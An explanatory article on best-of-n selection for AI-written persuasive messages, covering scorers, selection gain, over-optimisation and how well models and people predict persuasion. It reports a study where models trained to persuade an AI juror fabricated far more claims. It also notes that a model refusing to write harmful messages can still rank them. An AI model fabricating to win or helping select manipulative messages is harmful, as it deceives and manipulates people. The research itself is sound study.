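# Choosing the most persuasive of many AI-written messages: best-of-n selection in persuasion experiments

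## How a message is chosen for persuasiveness from many drafts

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes several candidate messages, a person or a program scores them, and the system sends only the one with the highest score. Here n is the number of candidates; some papers write best-of-k. Developers use the procedure for many purposes, including writing summaries and answering factual questions. In persuasion research, the score predicts how far a message will move its reader's opinion.

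The model that writes the drafts is the generator, and whatever ranks them is the scorer. The scorer is often a reward model, a model trained to predict a number, in this case how much the reader's attitude changes. It can also be an AI judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to choose the more persuasive message but not trained on data about people changing their minds. Other scorers include programs that predict clicks, and people.

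### One cycle

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the procedure, in which almost 77,000 adults in Britain talked with AI models about political issues. In the conditions that used selection, the generator produced 12 candidate replies to each message from a participant (20 in the last of the three studies). A reward model scored each candidate while the participant waited, and only the top-scoring reply appeared, so the participant saw an ordinary chat.

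In an invented example, a reader writes that her town should not build a bus lane because hardly anyone takes the bus. The system's operator wants her to support the lane. The generator writes four replies, and a reward model predicts how many points each would add to her support, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Draft (invented) | Predicted gain in support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A: describes a nurse who relies on the early bus | 3.1 | discarded |
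| B: gives passenger numbers from a similar town before and after a bus lane | 4.6 | sent |
| C: appeals to fairness between drivers and passengers | 2.2 | discarded |
| D: agrees that buses are empty now and blames the delays | 3.9 | discarded |

The four predictions average 3.45 points. A system that wrote only one reply might have produced any of the four, so if the predictions are right, B will persuade by 1.15 points more than a single draft would on average. When the participant answers, the system repeats the process with the whole conversation so far, including B, as the new prompt. Conversations in the British experiments averaged seven turns. At 12 drafts a turn, a conversation of that length takes 84 drafts to produce the seven messages the participant reads.

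In best-of-N selection, the generator draws replies $a_1, \dots, a_N$ to a prompt $x$, a function $s(x, a)$ scores them, and the system returns the $a_j$ with the highest score (notation from Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*). Setting $N$ to 1 gives the plain generator, which persuasion experiments need for comparison. Here it is the base condition, in which the same generator sends its single reply, with no selection and no training for persuasion.

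Best-of-n selection was used for other tasks before persuasion. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked paid workers to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict which one a worker would prefer, and used best-of-n to test how summary quality changes as one optimises harder against a given score. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, applied it to a model that answered questions using a web browser, drawing 4, 16 or 64 answers and keeping the one their reward model ranked first. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call the method "widely used". Adapting it to persuasion only requires changing what the score predicts, from which text people will prefer to which text will shift their views. Stiennon and colleagues anticipated something close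 to this when they warned that human feedback could be used to train a model to be more persuasive and to manipulate people's beliefs.

### Why the drafts differ

The drafts all answer the same prompt, but they differ because each is generated partly at random. A language model builds a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. That token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a reply that opens with "Passenger numbers" will go on very differently from one that opens with "I know a nurse".

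A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), a low temperature puts more weight on the most likely token, while a higher one selects rare tokens more often and makes the outputs more diverse. At the lower limit, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt produces the same reply every time and best-of-n would score n copies of one message.

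Raising the temperature makes drafts more varied but can also make them worse. Stiennon and colleagues set the temperature to zero for their main comparisons, where each model wrote one summary, because they found that this gave better summaries than higher settings. Nakano and colleagues, who used a scorer to discard bad drafts, chose 0.8 after testing with human raters.

### Selection, prompting and training

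Selection is easily confused with other ways to make a model more persuasive because they can be used together. The simplest of these is to tell the model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight instructions, ranging from a bare request to be as persuasive as possible to detailed strategies such as storytelling or heavy use of facts. These instructions change the prompt and therefore the drafts the generator is likely to write, whereas selection picks among drafts already written under one prompt. In the British experiments, the base condition also had these instructions, so any gain from selection there is over a model already told to persuade.

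Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine the probability of each next token, so that the model imitates a set of examples. Hackenburg and colleagues used 9,270 conversations from their first study, chosen because the participants' attitudes had ended up further towards the target position than their starting views and backgrounds would predict. This method also involves selection, but the selection is among finished conversations with other people, and it affects a new reader only through what the model learned from them.

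Reinforcement learning also adjusts the weights, but it uses a score instead of examples. The model writes, receives a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small open models this way to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey. Another AI model played the juror, and the reward was almost entirely the rise in its stated probability of conviction over three rounds of argument. Against an initially sceptical juror, the trained models went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six after 100 training steps. They also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, although they had not been trained on either task. Because the juror was an AI model, the experiment does not show how much such a model would persuade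 people.

Best-of-n can use the same reward model as reinforcement learning, but "as a reranker rather than as a training objective", in the words of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The generator's weights don't change, so the model writes as it did before if the operator switches off the scorer.

Selecting among n drafts can make a reply at most n times as likely to be sent, which follows from a formula in Schweisthal and colleagues. If a reply scores higher than a fraction u of everything the generator might write to that prompt, and there are no ties, selection multiplies its chance of being sent by $n u^{n-1}$. With 12 drafts, a reply at the very top of the range becomes 12 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 170 times less likely. A message that the generator would almost never write therefore remains rare unless n is enormous. Training does not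 have this fixed limit.

Within that limit, selection can still work better than reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues compared the two methods using the same reward model. Human raters preferred the best of 64 answers to the unselected model's answer 68% of the time, but preferred the answer from the model trained by reinforcement learning only 58% of the time. The raters were judging the quality of answers, so the result may not carry over to persuasion.

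Reinforcement learning and best-of-n also use computing power at different stages. Stiennon and colleagues needed roughly 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days) to train their larger model by reinforcement learning. Best-of-n requires no training of the generator, but it must generate n drafts for every message sent. It also works on models whose weights the operator cannot change, so Hackenburg and colleagues could apply it to commercial models that they were unable to fine-tune themselves. Their paper lists the method under "persuasion post-training", which can mislead because, in the condition that used selection alone, only the reward model had been trained for persuasion.

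### Predicted and measured effect

Every version of best-of-n described so far selects a message by its predicted effect, before anyone has read it. Marketers have long selected messages by their measured effect, using A/B tests. They show version A to one random part of an audience and version B to another, count the purchases, clicks or donations, and send the better performer to everyone else.

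The A/B test gives better evidence because it measures what readers did. But it requires many people to receive the same text, and only one person reads a reply to their remark about buses. Prediction is therefore the only way to select replies within a conversation. However, the predicted score can differ from what it is meant to measure, so in their analysis Schweisthal and colleagues use the score to choose the reply and a separate measure, such as the click-through rate, to judge that choice. Over-optimisation means selecting so strongly on an imperfect score that true quality stops rising or falls.

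Predictions of a message's persuasiveness can themselves be based on measurements. A reward model trained on past changes of attitude uses measurements from earlier readers to predict how a new reader will respond. An AI judge relies only on what it learned about persuasive writing in its general training. There is more reason to trust the reward model, at least on readers and topics like those it was trained on.

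### How experiments measure persuasion

Testing whether a chosen message persuades people requires a measure that does not depend on the scorer. The British experiments shared a design in which participants first answered three questions about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. One policy was to cut the UK's net carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if this made food, fuel and housing more expensive. Participants were asked whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the second answer so that a high number always means support. Participants also explained their view in writing. They were then randomly assigned to a persuasive conversation or a control group, most of whose members chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic, such as cats or working from home. Afterwards, everyone answered the three questions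 again.

The persuasive effect is the average final attitude of the persuaded participants minus that of the control group, in percentage points (pp). For example, if the persuaded group averages 56 at the end and the control group averages 48, the effect is 8pp.

Subtracting each person's first answer from their second would include changes the message didn't cause. People's answers drift when they are asked twice, and writing out their reasons may itself shift their views. The control group also answered twice and wrote out its reasons, so subtracting its average removes these changes. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. Adjusting for each participant's first answer makes the estimate more precise.

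An effect of 8pp is an average movement along the scale, which many small shifts or a few large ones could produce. It does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. Relative figures also need care. Hackenburg and colleagues report an effect of 10.60pp when the prompt told the model to rely on facts and evidence, and 8.34pp when it only told the model to be persuasive. The first effect is 27% larger, a difference of 2.26pp.

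These comparisons with a control group measure the effect of the whole conversation, so they don't isolate the effect of selection. To isolate it, researchers randomly assign participants to the same generator either with or without selection, then compare the two groups' final attitudes. Any difference beyond chance is the effect of selection.

The measure records only what people report minutes after a conversation they were paid to take part in. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again a month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, used without best-of-n selection, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the study with several universities, leaves open in its account, *How do AI models persuade?*, whether people would sit through such long, fact-heavy discussions outside a survey.

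The effect of selection can be measured as the points of attitude change it adds beyond what the same generator achieves with a single reply. It is harder to determine whether choosing a message this way makes it manipulative. A generator that wrote only one draft could have sent exactly the same words as reply B in the bus-lane example. Under a causal-history account of manipulation, which evaluates a message by how and why it was sent, the two identical replies might still deserve different verdicts, because one was sent only after scoring highest for its predicted effect on the reader's attitude.

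## How much choosing among n drafts can gain

The gain from selection depends on how much the drafts differ in their true effect, how well the scorer ranks them and how many there are. If true effects and scores both roughly follow a normal distribution, the expected gain over sending a single draft is

$$\text{gain} \approx \rho\,\sigma\,m(n).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, ρ is the correlation between a draft's score and its true effect, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

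To derive this, we start with the highest score, which for 12 drafts is on average m(12) = 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Because scores only partly reflect true effects, a draft that scores z standard deviations above the mean has a true effect that is, on average, ρσz above the mean. Replacing z with m(n) gives the formula. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses an equivalent result, the breeder's equation, which geneticists developed to predict how much a trait improves when only the best animals breed.

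The table uses invented values, a σ of 2pp and a ρ of 0.3.

| Drafts (n) | m(n) | Expected gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

Choosing among 4 drafts gives 63% of the gain from choosing among 12. Going from 12 to 20 drafts requires two-thirds more text and increases the gain by about 15%. An operator could get the same improvement by raising ρ from 0.30 to 0.34. For very large n, m(n) approaches $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, but Hu and Tang point out that this approximation gives 1.67 at n = 4, instead of the correct 1.03.

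Both σ and ρ refer to drafts written for the same reader at the same point in a conversation. People may differ greatly in how much they change their minds, but this variation adds nothing to σ because the system can't choose its reader. A reward model might predict very well which people will change their minds, perhaps from their starting attitudes, and still rank 12 replies to one person no better than chance. Its accuracy across finished conversations can therefore overstate ρ.

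Instead of a correlation, researchers often report the share of pairs in which a scorer picks the better of two messages. Under the normal model, that share is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. A scorer with a ρ of 0.3 orders 60% of pairs correctly, which rises to 67% at a ρ of 0.5 and 80% at 0.81. Selection gains nothing if ρ is zero and makes the message less persuasive if ρ is negative. The size of ρ for real readers has to be measured.

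### Drafts that barely differ

If the generator writes 12 paraphrases of one argument, σ is close to zero, and choosing the best one gains almost nothing even with a perfect scorer. Generating more drafts is an inefficient way to make up for a smaller σ. If σ halves, an operator would need roughly a thousand drafts to match the gain that 12 gave before.

Commercial models may well have this problem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on human preferences narrows the range of its answers, and that raising the temperature cannot restore the lost variety. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that even the most capable models remain much less varied than people. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that narrowing depends on the model and the dataset, and that some models produce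 more variety than the texts they are meant to match.

Variety in wording doesn't guarantee variety in persuasive effect, which is what σ measures. *Sampling More, Getting Less* counts diversity only among valid, useful outputs, and a similar restriction is needed when estimating the gain from selection. If a higher temperature only adds a few incoherent drafts, σ rises, but the scorer will discard those drafts and the best one will be no better. The formula then overstates the gain, because it assumes that drafts spread as far above the average as below it.

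### How far selection shifts the generator's output

Selection makes some replies more likely than they would be from the generator alone. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability with selection to its probability without selection, averaged over the replies the system sends. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means that selection left the probabilities unchanged.

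For best-of-n, the calculation starts from the multiplier $n u^{n-1}$ given earlier, where u is the fraction of possible replies that a reply outscores. Its logarithm is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$. For the winner of n drafts, $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$, so the divergence is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 1.57 nats for 12 drafts and 2.05 for 20. A shift of 1.57 nats means selection made a typical sent reply about 4.8 times as likely.

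Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to write the same reply twice, which should hold for messages of a paragraph or more. It can be far too high when there are few possible replies. If a generator can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, the expression grows without limit as the number of drafts increases, but the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats.

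Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected draft beats a fresh single draft at most n/(n+1) of the time by the scorer's own ranking. With 12 candidate drafts and one fresh draft, each of the 13 is equally likely to rank highest, so the selected draft wins 12 times in 13, or 92%, if there are no ties. The limit holds for any scorer, even one that ranks drafts by their number of commas. A high win rate according to the scorer that made the selection is therefore no evidence of persuasion.

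The divergence also limits the gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if true effects are normal, no method that shifts the output by K nats can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For 12 drafts, the shift is 1.57 nats and the limit is 1.77σ. Choosing among them with a perfect scorer would gain 1.63σ, or 92% of the limit. Best-of-n therefore gains nearly as much as any method could with the same shift, and a disappointing result is more likely to come from a small σ or a poor scorer than from the selection method.

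### The winner's inflated score

The winning draft's score usually overstates how persuasive the draft is. A draft can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and the winner has probably benefited from both. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated what the item is worth.

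If each score equals the true effect plus independent random error, then on average only a fraction ρ² of the winner's lead over the other drafts is real. In the bus-lane example, reply B's predicted effect was 1.15 points above the average draft's. If ρ were 0.5, its expected true lead would be a quarter of that, about 0.29 points.

Hu and Tang measured how much of such a lead remains when the winner is tested again. In their experiments, language models wrote new versions of their own instructions in batches of four. The researchers chose the best version in each batch by its score on 16 test questions, then tested it on other questions. Between 1% and 51% of its lead remained, depending on the setting. An A/B test with few readers has the same weakness, because part of the winning advertisement's measured advantage comes from which readers happened to see it.

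A reward model can avoid the inflation if its predictions are already pulled far enough toward the average. When its errors are large, a well-fitted model predicts an effect close to the average for every draft, and the small differences it still predicts between drafts are right on average, at least for readers like those in its training data. An error that raises every draft's score equally doesn't change which draft is chosen, but it makes the predicted persuasive effect too high.

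AI judges add another source of error because their scores for the same message can vary from one call to the next. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) points out that the highest score therefore rises with the number of candidates, even if every candidate has the same average score. It shows that scoring the winner once more and reporting only the new score gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's average rating for that message, provided that repeated scores are independent and have a stable average. However, a judge that consistently overrates emotional stories will still overrate them in the new score.

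### When more selection makes the message worse

The formula assumes that the scorer is as reliable for its highest-scoring drafts as for ordinary ones. Under that assumption, more drafts always help if ρ is positive. The assumption is more likely to fail when n is large, because the selected draft then tends to have an extreme score and may be unlike anything in the scorer's training data.

The classic demonstration is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and trained other reward models to predict its preferences. They used those models to select among as many as 60,000 answers and checked the winners against the large model. The true score first rose with n and then fell, following

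$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where α and β depend on the scorer. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond that point additional selection is over-optimisation. Larger scorers and more training data gave better results, while scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to scorers applying a pattern outside the range where it holds. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the scorer will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving answers. They argue that random error of the kind behind the winner's curse cannot explain the fall, because it reduces the gain from each step up in score but still leaves higher-scoring answers better on average.

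Khalaf and colleagues later proved that, as n grows, the expected true score under best-of-n can change direction at most once, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In one of their simulations, the scorer was perfect except among the top 5% of drafts, where a higher score meant a worse draft. By about 50 drafts, best-of-n did noticeably worse than a softer method that picks at random but favours high scores. Best-of-n picks a draft from that top 5% in 46% of cases with 12 drafts, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50, so a small region of error can affect many messages even at modest n.

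*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on a set of school mathematics problems. When it used a scorer that gives unfamiliar answers lower scores, results kept improving as n grew. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers an explanation of the decline for problems with checkable answers. If wrong answers' scores vary widely enough, the highest scores will increasingly belong to wrong answers as n grows, even when right answers score better on average. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the shortfall from the best attainable result grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ times the scorer's error.

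Training the scorer on more data raises the peak true score, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected among up to 8,192 answers. The best true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact relationship is uncertain, but under either one, each further improvement takes many times more data.

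In all these experiments, the true score was another model's rating or a correct answer. The results make over-optimisation plausible in persuasion, but they don't show whether 12 or 20 drafts are enough to cause it. Testing this would require researchers to randomly assign participants to different values of n and see where attitude change stops rising.

### Tournaments

An AI judge that compares two drafts at a time can choose a winner by single elimination. The system pairs the drafts, advances the better one from each pair, and repeats until one remains. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) notes that this takes n − 1 comparisons, so 16 drafts need 15.

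To be selected, the best of 16 drafts must win four comparisons in a row. If the judge is right with probability $p$ in each comparison, independently of the others, the best draft is selected with probability $p^4$. The gains in the last column are based on the same assumption and on normally distributed true effects.

| Judge's accuracy per comparison | Chance that the best of 16 wins | Expected gain |
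|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% | 0 |
| 70% | 24% | 0.86σ |
| 80% | 41% | 1.22σ |
| 90% | 66% | 1.52σ |
| 100% | 100% | 1.77σ |

A judge that is right 80% of the time misses the best draft more than half the time, but it still achieves 69% of the possible gain because the draft it picks instead is usually a good one. This may help explain why *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* found that early elimination of strong candidates was rarely a concern, although its candidates were solutions to problems, not persuasive messages.

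Real judges' accuracy varies. They probably make more mistakes when two drafts are close, and those mistakes reduce the gain less. If a judge gave each draft one imperfect score and always chose the higher, as in the normal model, 80% accuracy would gain 1.43σ instead of 1.22σ. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), which used tournaments to evaluate answers, notes that the order of the two texts influences an AI judge's decision. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this bias but doubles the number of calls from 15 to 30.

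### Choosing again at every turn

In a conversation, each choice influences what the reader writes next, so the formula for a single message is only a rough guide. A reader who has already accepted the passenger figures can't be moved by them again, and the reply that helps most now may lead the discussion to the weakest part of the operator's case. The gain from seven turns is therefore not just seven times the gain from one. Ranking replies by their predicted immediate effect ignores these later consequences. Ranking them by the reader's predicted final attitude takes the consequences into account, but the early rankings are probably less reliable because they depend on everything the reader has yet to write.

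The shift in output adds up across turns. Seven choices among 12 drafts can move the distribution of whole conversations by up to 11 nats, about as far as a single choice among 160,000 finished conversations would. Gao and colleagues reached only about 10 nats by choosing among 60,000 answers. A small n at each turn can therefore amount to strong selection over a conversation. Whether this leads to over-optimisation depends on how accurately the scorer rates conversations that its earlier choices have shaped.

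### The cost of extra drafts

A reward model scores each draft separately, so a seven-turn conversation with 12 drafts per turn takes 84 scoring calls. A 16-draft tournament at every turn would take 112 drafts and 105 comparisons, with the judge reading two drafts in each comparison. The system can generate and score drafts in parallel, so the reader need not wait 12 times as long for 12 drafts, but the four rounds of a tournament must happen one after another.

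*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that the expected reward rises with n, but each further draft adds less. In the invented example with σ = 2pp and ρ = 0.3, the second draft adds 0.34pp and the thirteenth adds 0.02pp, though both cost about the same to write. An operator who sends many messages might prefer to pay once to train the generator to imitate the selected replies, rather than pay for extra drafts of every message.

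Another way to reduce the number of drafts is to stop as soon as one is good enough. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that generates drafts until one scores above a threshold. If the threshold admits the top twelfth of drafts, the procedure writes 12 on average, the same number as best-of-12, but under the normal model it gains 1.84ρσ instead of 1.63ρσ. It also moves the output further from the model's original distribution, by 2.48 nats instead of 1.57, and the operator must know in advance what counts as a high score for that prompt. Because the number of drafts varies, some readers would wait much longer than others.

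## How well models and people predict which message will persuade

The gain from selection is proportional to ρ, the correlation between a draft's score and its true effect on the reader. The likely value of ρ depends largely on what the scorer learned from.

| What the scorer learned from | Input | Output | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured attitude change | The conversation so far and a draft reply | Predicted attitude or change in attitude | Favours what works on paid survey participants within minutes |
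| Records of winning arguments | A stated opinion and a reply to it | Probability that the reply wins | Favours what earns public acknowledgement from people who asked for a debate |
| Clicks and purchases | A message, often with data about the recipient | Probability of a click or purchase | Favours curiosity, and messages that went to people who were already interested |
| No persuasion data, only a prompt | Instructions, one or two messages and sometimes their context | A rating or a choice | Favours whatever looks persuasive, and can depend on the order of the messages |

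Some studies report the share of message pairs that a scorer orders correctly, and others report how closely its predictions match the results of many different experiments. Best-of-n depends on how accurately the scorer ranks similar drafts for one reader, which neither measure quite captures.

### Picking the argument that won

On Reddit's forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the reply that changed it. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) used 4,263 pairs of arguments from the forum. Each pair contained one argument that had earned a delta and one that had not, both from the same discussion and with similar vocabulary. They set aside 807 of the pairs for testing.

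The researchers first showed language models two arguments together and asked which was more persuasive. The models tended to choose whichever came second, regardless of content. Paraphrasing the arguments several times before comparing them left accuracy close to chance. They therefore had the models score each argument separately.

Their method uses six persuasion strategies: attacking someone's reputation, distracting from the topic, using loaded or confusing wording, oversimplifying, justifying a claim, and calling on the reader to act or think in a certain way. For each strategy, the model writes an analysis of whether the argument uses it and how that contributes to persuasion, then gives a score from 1 to 10 based on that analysis. The argument with the higher average score is the predicted winner. If the averages tie, a model rephrases the arguments and the scoring starts again.

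Averaging gives every strategy equal weight. An argument that scores 9 for justification and 2 for each of the other five strategies averages 3.2, so it ranks below one that scores 4 on all six. To avoid weighting the strategies equally, Labruna and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the scores, using the deltas in the training pairs to learn which combinations win. The table gives the range of results across five language models. The last column converts accuracy to ρ with the normal model used to calculate the gain.

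| Scoring method | Correct choices | Equivalent ρ |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, argument alone | 54–57% | 0.12–0.21 |
| One rating, with the original post | 59–62% | 0.28–0.37 |
| Average of six strategy scores | 61–63% | 0.33–0.39 |
| Neural network trained on the strategy scores | 61–65% | 0.35–0.44 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the model read the post that the argument answers. Averaging six scores raised accuracy by only about one percentage point across the five models compared with a single rating that used the post, and it made one model slightly less accurate. The neural network's advantage over averaging was statistically significant for only one model, OpenAI's o3.

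A more capable model didn't necessarily judge better. With simple averaging, o3 was correct 60.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, 60.7%. Newer models may do better, but part of the difficulty is probably that a delta depends on one poster's beliefs and mood, which the text only partly reveals.

The equivalent values of ρ are rough for the same reason. One person's decision is a noisy measure of an argument's average effect, and this noise makes a scorer look worse than it is. But each pair contains one argument that succeeded and one that failed, written by different people. These probably differ more than two drafts that one generator writes to the same prompt, which makes the task easier than best-of-n. The neural network was right in 64–69% of pairs about food and culture, and in 59–65% of pairs about economics and politics, the subjects of most persuasion experiments.

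Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, gave two Llama models a different task on data from the same forum. The models read a discussion up to a random point and forecast whether the poster would eventually award a delta. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate than one based only on how often deltas occur, even after the researchers rescaled them using some of the actual outcomes. This suggests that ranking replies early in a conversation by the reader's predicted final attitude may work poorly.

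### Professional judgement

Campaigns often rely on experienced staff to choose their messages. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested practitioners' judgement with 172 messages about 21 political issues. They took the messages from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One message argued for legalising marijuana by citing a poll in which 66% of Americans supported it (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024).

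To estimate each message's effect, researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or no messages, then asked for their opinions on those issues. Another 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted how effective the messages would be. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop messages. Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance. The public expected the messages to have much larger effects than they actually had, but after allowing for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Even highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better.

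Noise in the measured effects may account for some of this failure. The study collected 67,215 opinions, including the control group's, which is at most about 390 per message. Suppose people's opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points and the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point (both values are invented). A forecaster who knew every true effect would still predict the measured order of two messages only about 69% of the time. An analysis that doesn't correct for this noise will understate every forecaster's skill.

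Experts did somewhat better in a smaller study, *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks. The forecasts correlated with the measured effects, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. Because the study covered only seven messages, it is weaker evidence about how well people can rank messages than Broockman and colleagues' study, which covered 172.

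Even though these predictions failed, some messages do work better than others. *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt's 2022 thesis on large survey experiments, concludes that one campaign message may be many times more effective than another with the same goal. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examined tests of 617 campaign advertisements and found small but meaningful differences in effect. It also found that common theories of what makes advertising persuasive predicted these differences only to a limited extent, and worked in some contexts but not others. An AI judge that learned the same theories from books and articles may therefore share their weaknesses.

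### Simulating the audience

A researcher can ask a language model to answer as members of the audience would, instead of asking it which message is better. Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, tested this approach on 70 survey experiments in the United States, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of the experimental material. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated answers to two versions.

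GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for experiments that no one had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't explain it. GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. Doubling every score doesn't change which draft ranks first, so this error would not affect best-of-n selection.

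Pooling may explain how GPT-4 could match human forecasters and still be useful, even though practitioners do barely better than chance. Averaging many people's forecasts cancels out errors that they don't share. If each person's predictions correlate with the true effects at only 0.1 and their errors are independent, the average of 100 people's predictions correlates at 0.71. Real forecasters share many misconceptions, so the improvement is smaller.

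*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that simulation can sometimes approximate human behaviour but is unreliable. Bickley notes that GPT-4's accuracy in the 70 experiments was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

Bickley also describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. A model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages might still rank messages that someone else supplies. In best-of-n, the generator and the scorer can be different models, so safeguards on what a model writes don't necessarily prevent people from using it to select harmful messages.

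### Differences between topics and between drafts

The 70 experiments covered different subjects and treatments, so a model can get a high correlation across them by recognising which subjects people are willing to change their minds about. That correlation therefore does not show that the model could rank 12 replies about a bus lane by persuasiveness.

Suppose, for example, that messages' average effects vary between topics with a standard deviation of 4pp, while the effects of drafts on the same topic vary with a standard deviation of 1pp. A scorer that predicted the topic's average effect for every draft would have a correlation of 0.97 with the true effects across all topics, but it couldn't help choose between drafts on the same topic.

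Ashokkumar and colleagues' second set of data, 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), is closer to the task of selecting among messages. Correlations were lower than in the first set, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. But researchers usually choose the treatments in a megastudy because they differ in some interesting way. Twelve replies from one generator may share an argument and most of their facts, so accuracy would probably fall further.

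Labruna and colleagues' pairs are closer in this respect, because both arguments in a pair answer the same post. The 61–65% accuracy on these pairs is therefore a better starting estimate for an AI judge in best-of-n than the strong correlations from survey experiments. It implies a ρ not far above the 0.3 in the earlier invented example, where choosing among 12 drafts gained about 1 percentage point.

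### Looking persuasive and changing minds

People who rate how persuasive a message is are judging its quality, and they are often not the people it is meant to persuade. Their ratings can differ from the message's measured effect. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) notes that ratings and effects often go together, but that improving people's opinion of a message does not necessarily change their attitude to the policy.

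A message's perceived strength can differ from its persuasive effect for several reasons. A supporter may admire an argument for the bus lane but already be at 95 on the 100-point scale, so their support can't rise much. A familiar argument may strike everyone as strong but have no effect because its audience has already taken it into account. A rater who agrees with the conclusion may also overlook a tone that would irritate an opponent.

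In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* (2023), a series of studies from early in the COVID pandemic, participants first rated the persuasiveness of many short messages, and several scored significantly higher than a standard public health message. The researchers then chose four messages based on these ratings and measured whether reading them increased people's intention to follow health guidelines. In one study, all four did better than no message, but across three studies none consistently did better than the standard message.

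An AI judge's choice also depends on the criterion in its prompt. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model choose the most persuasive of several arguments addressed to it, using a prompt that included the words "you are NOT judging truth".

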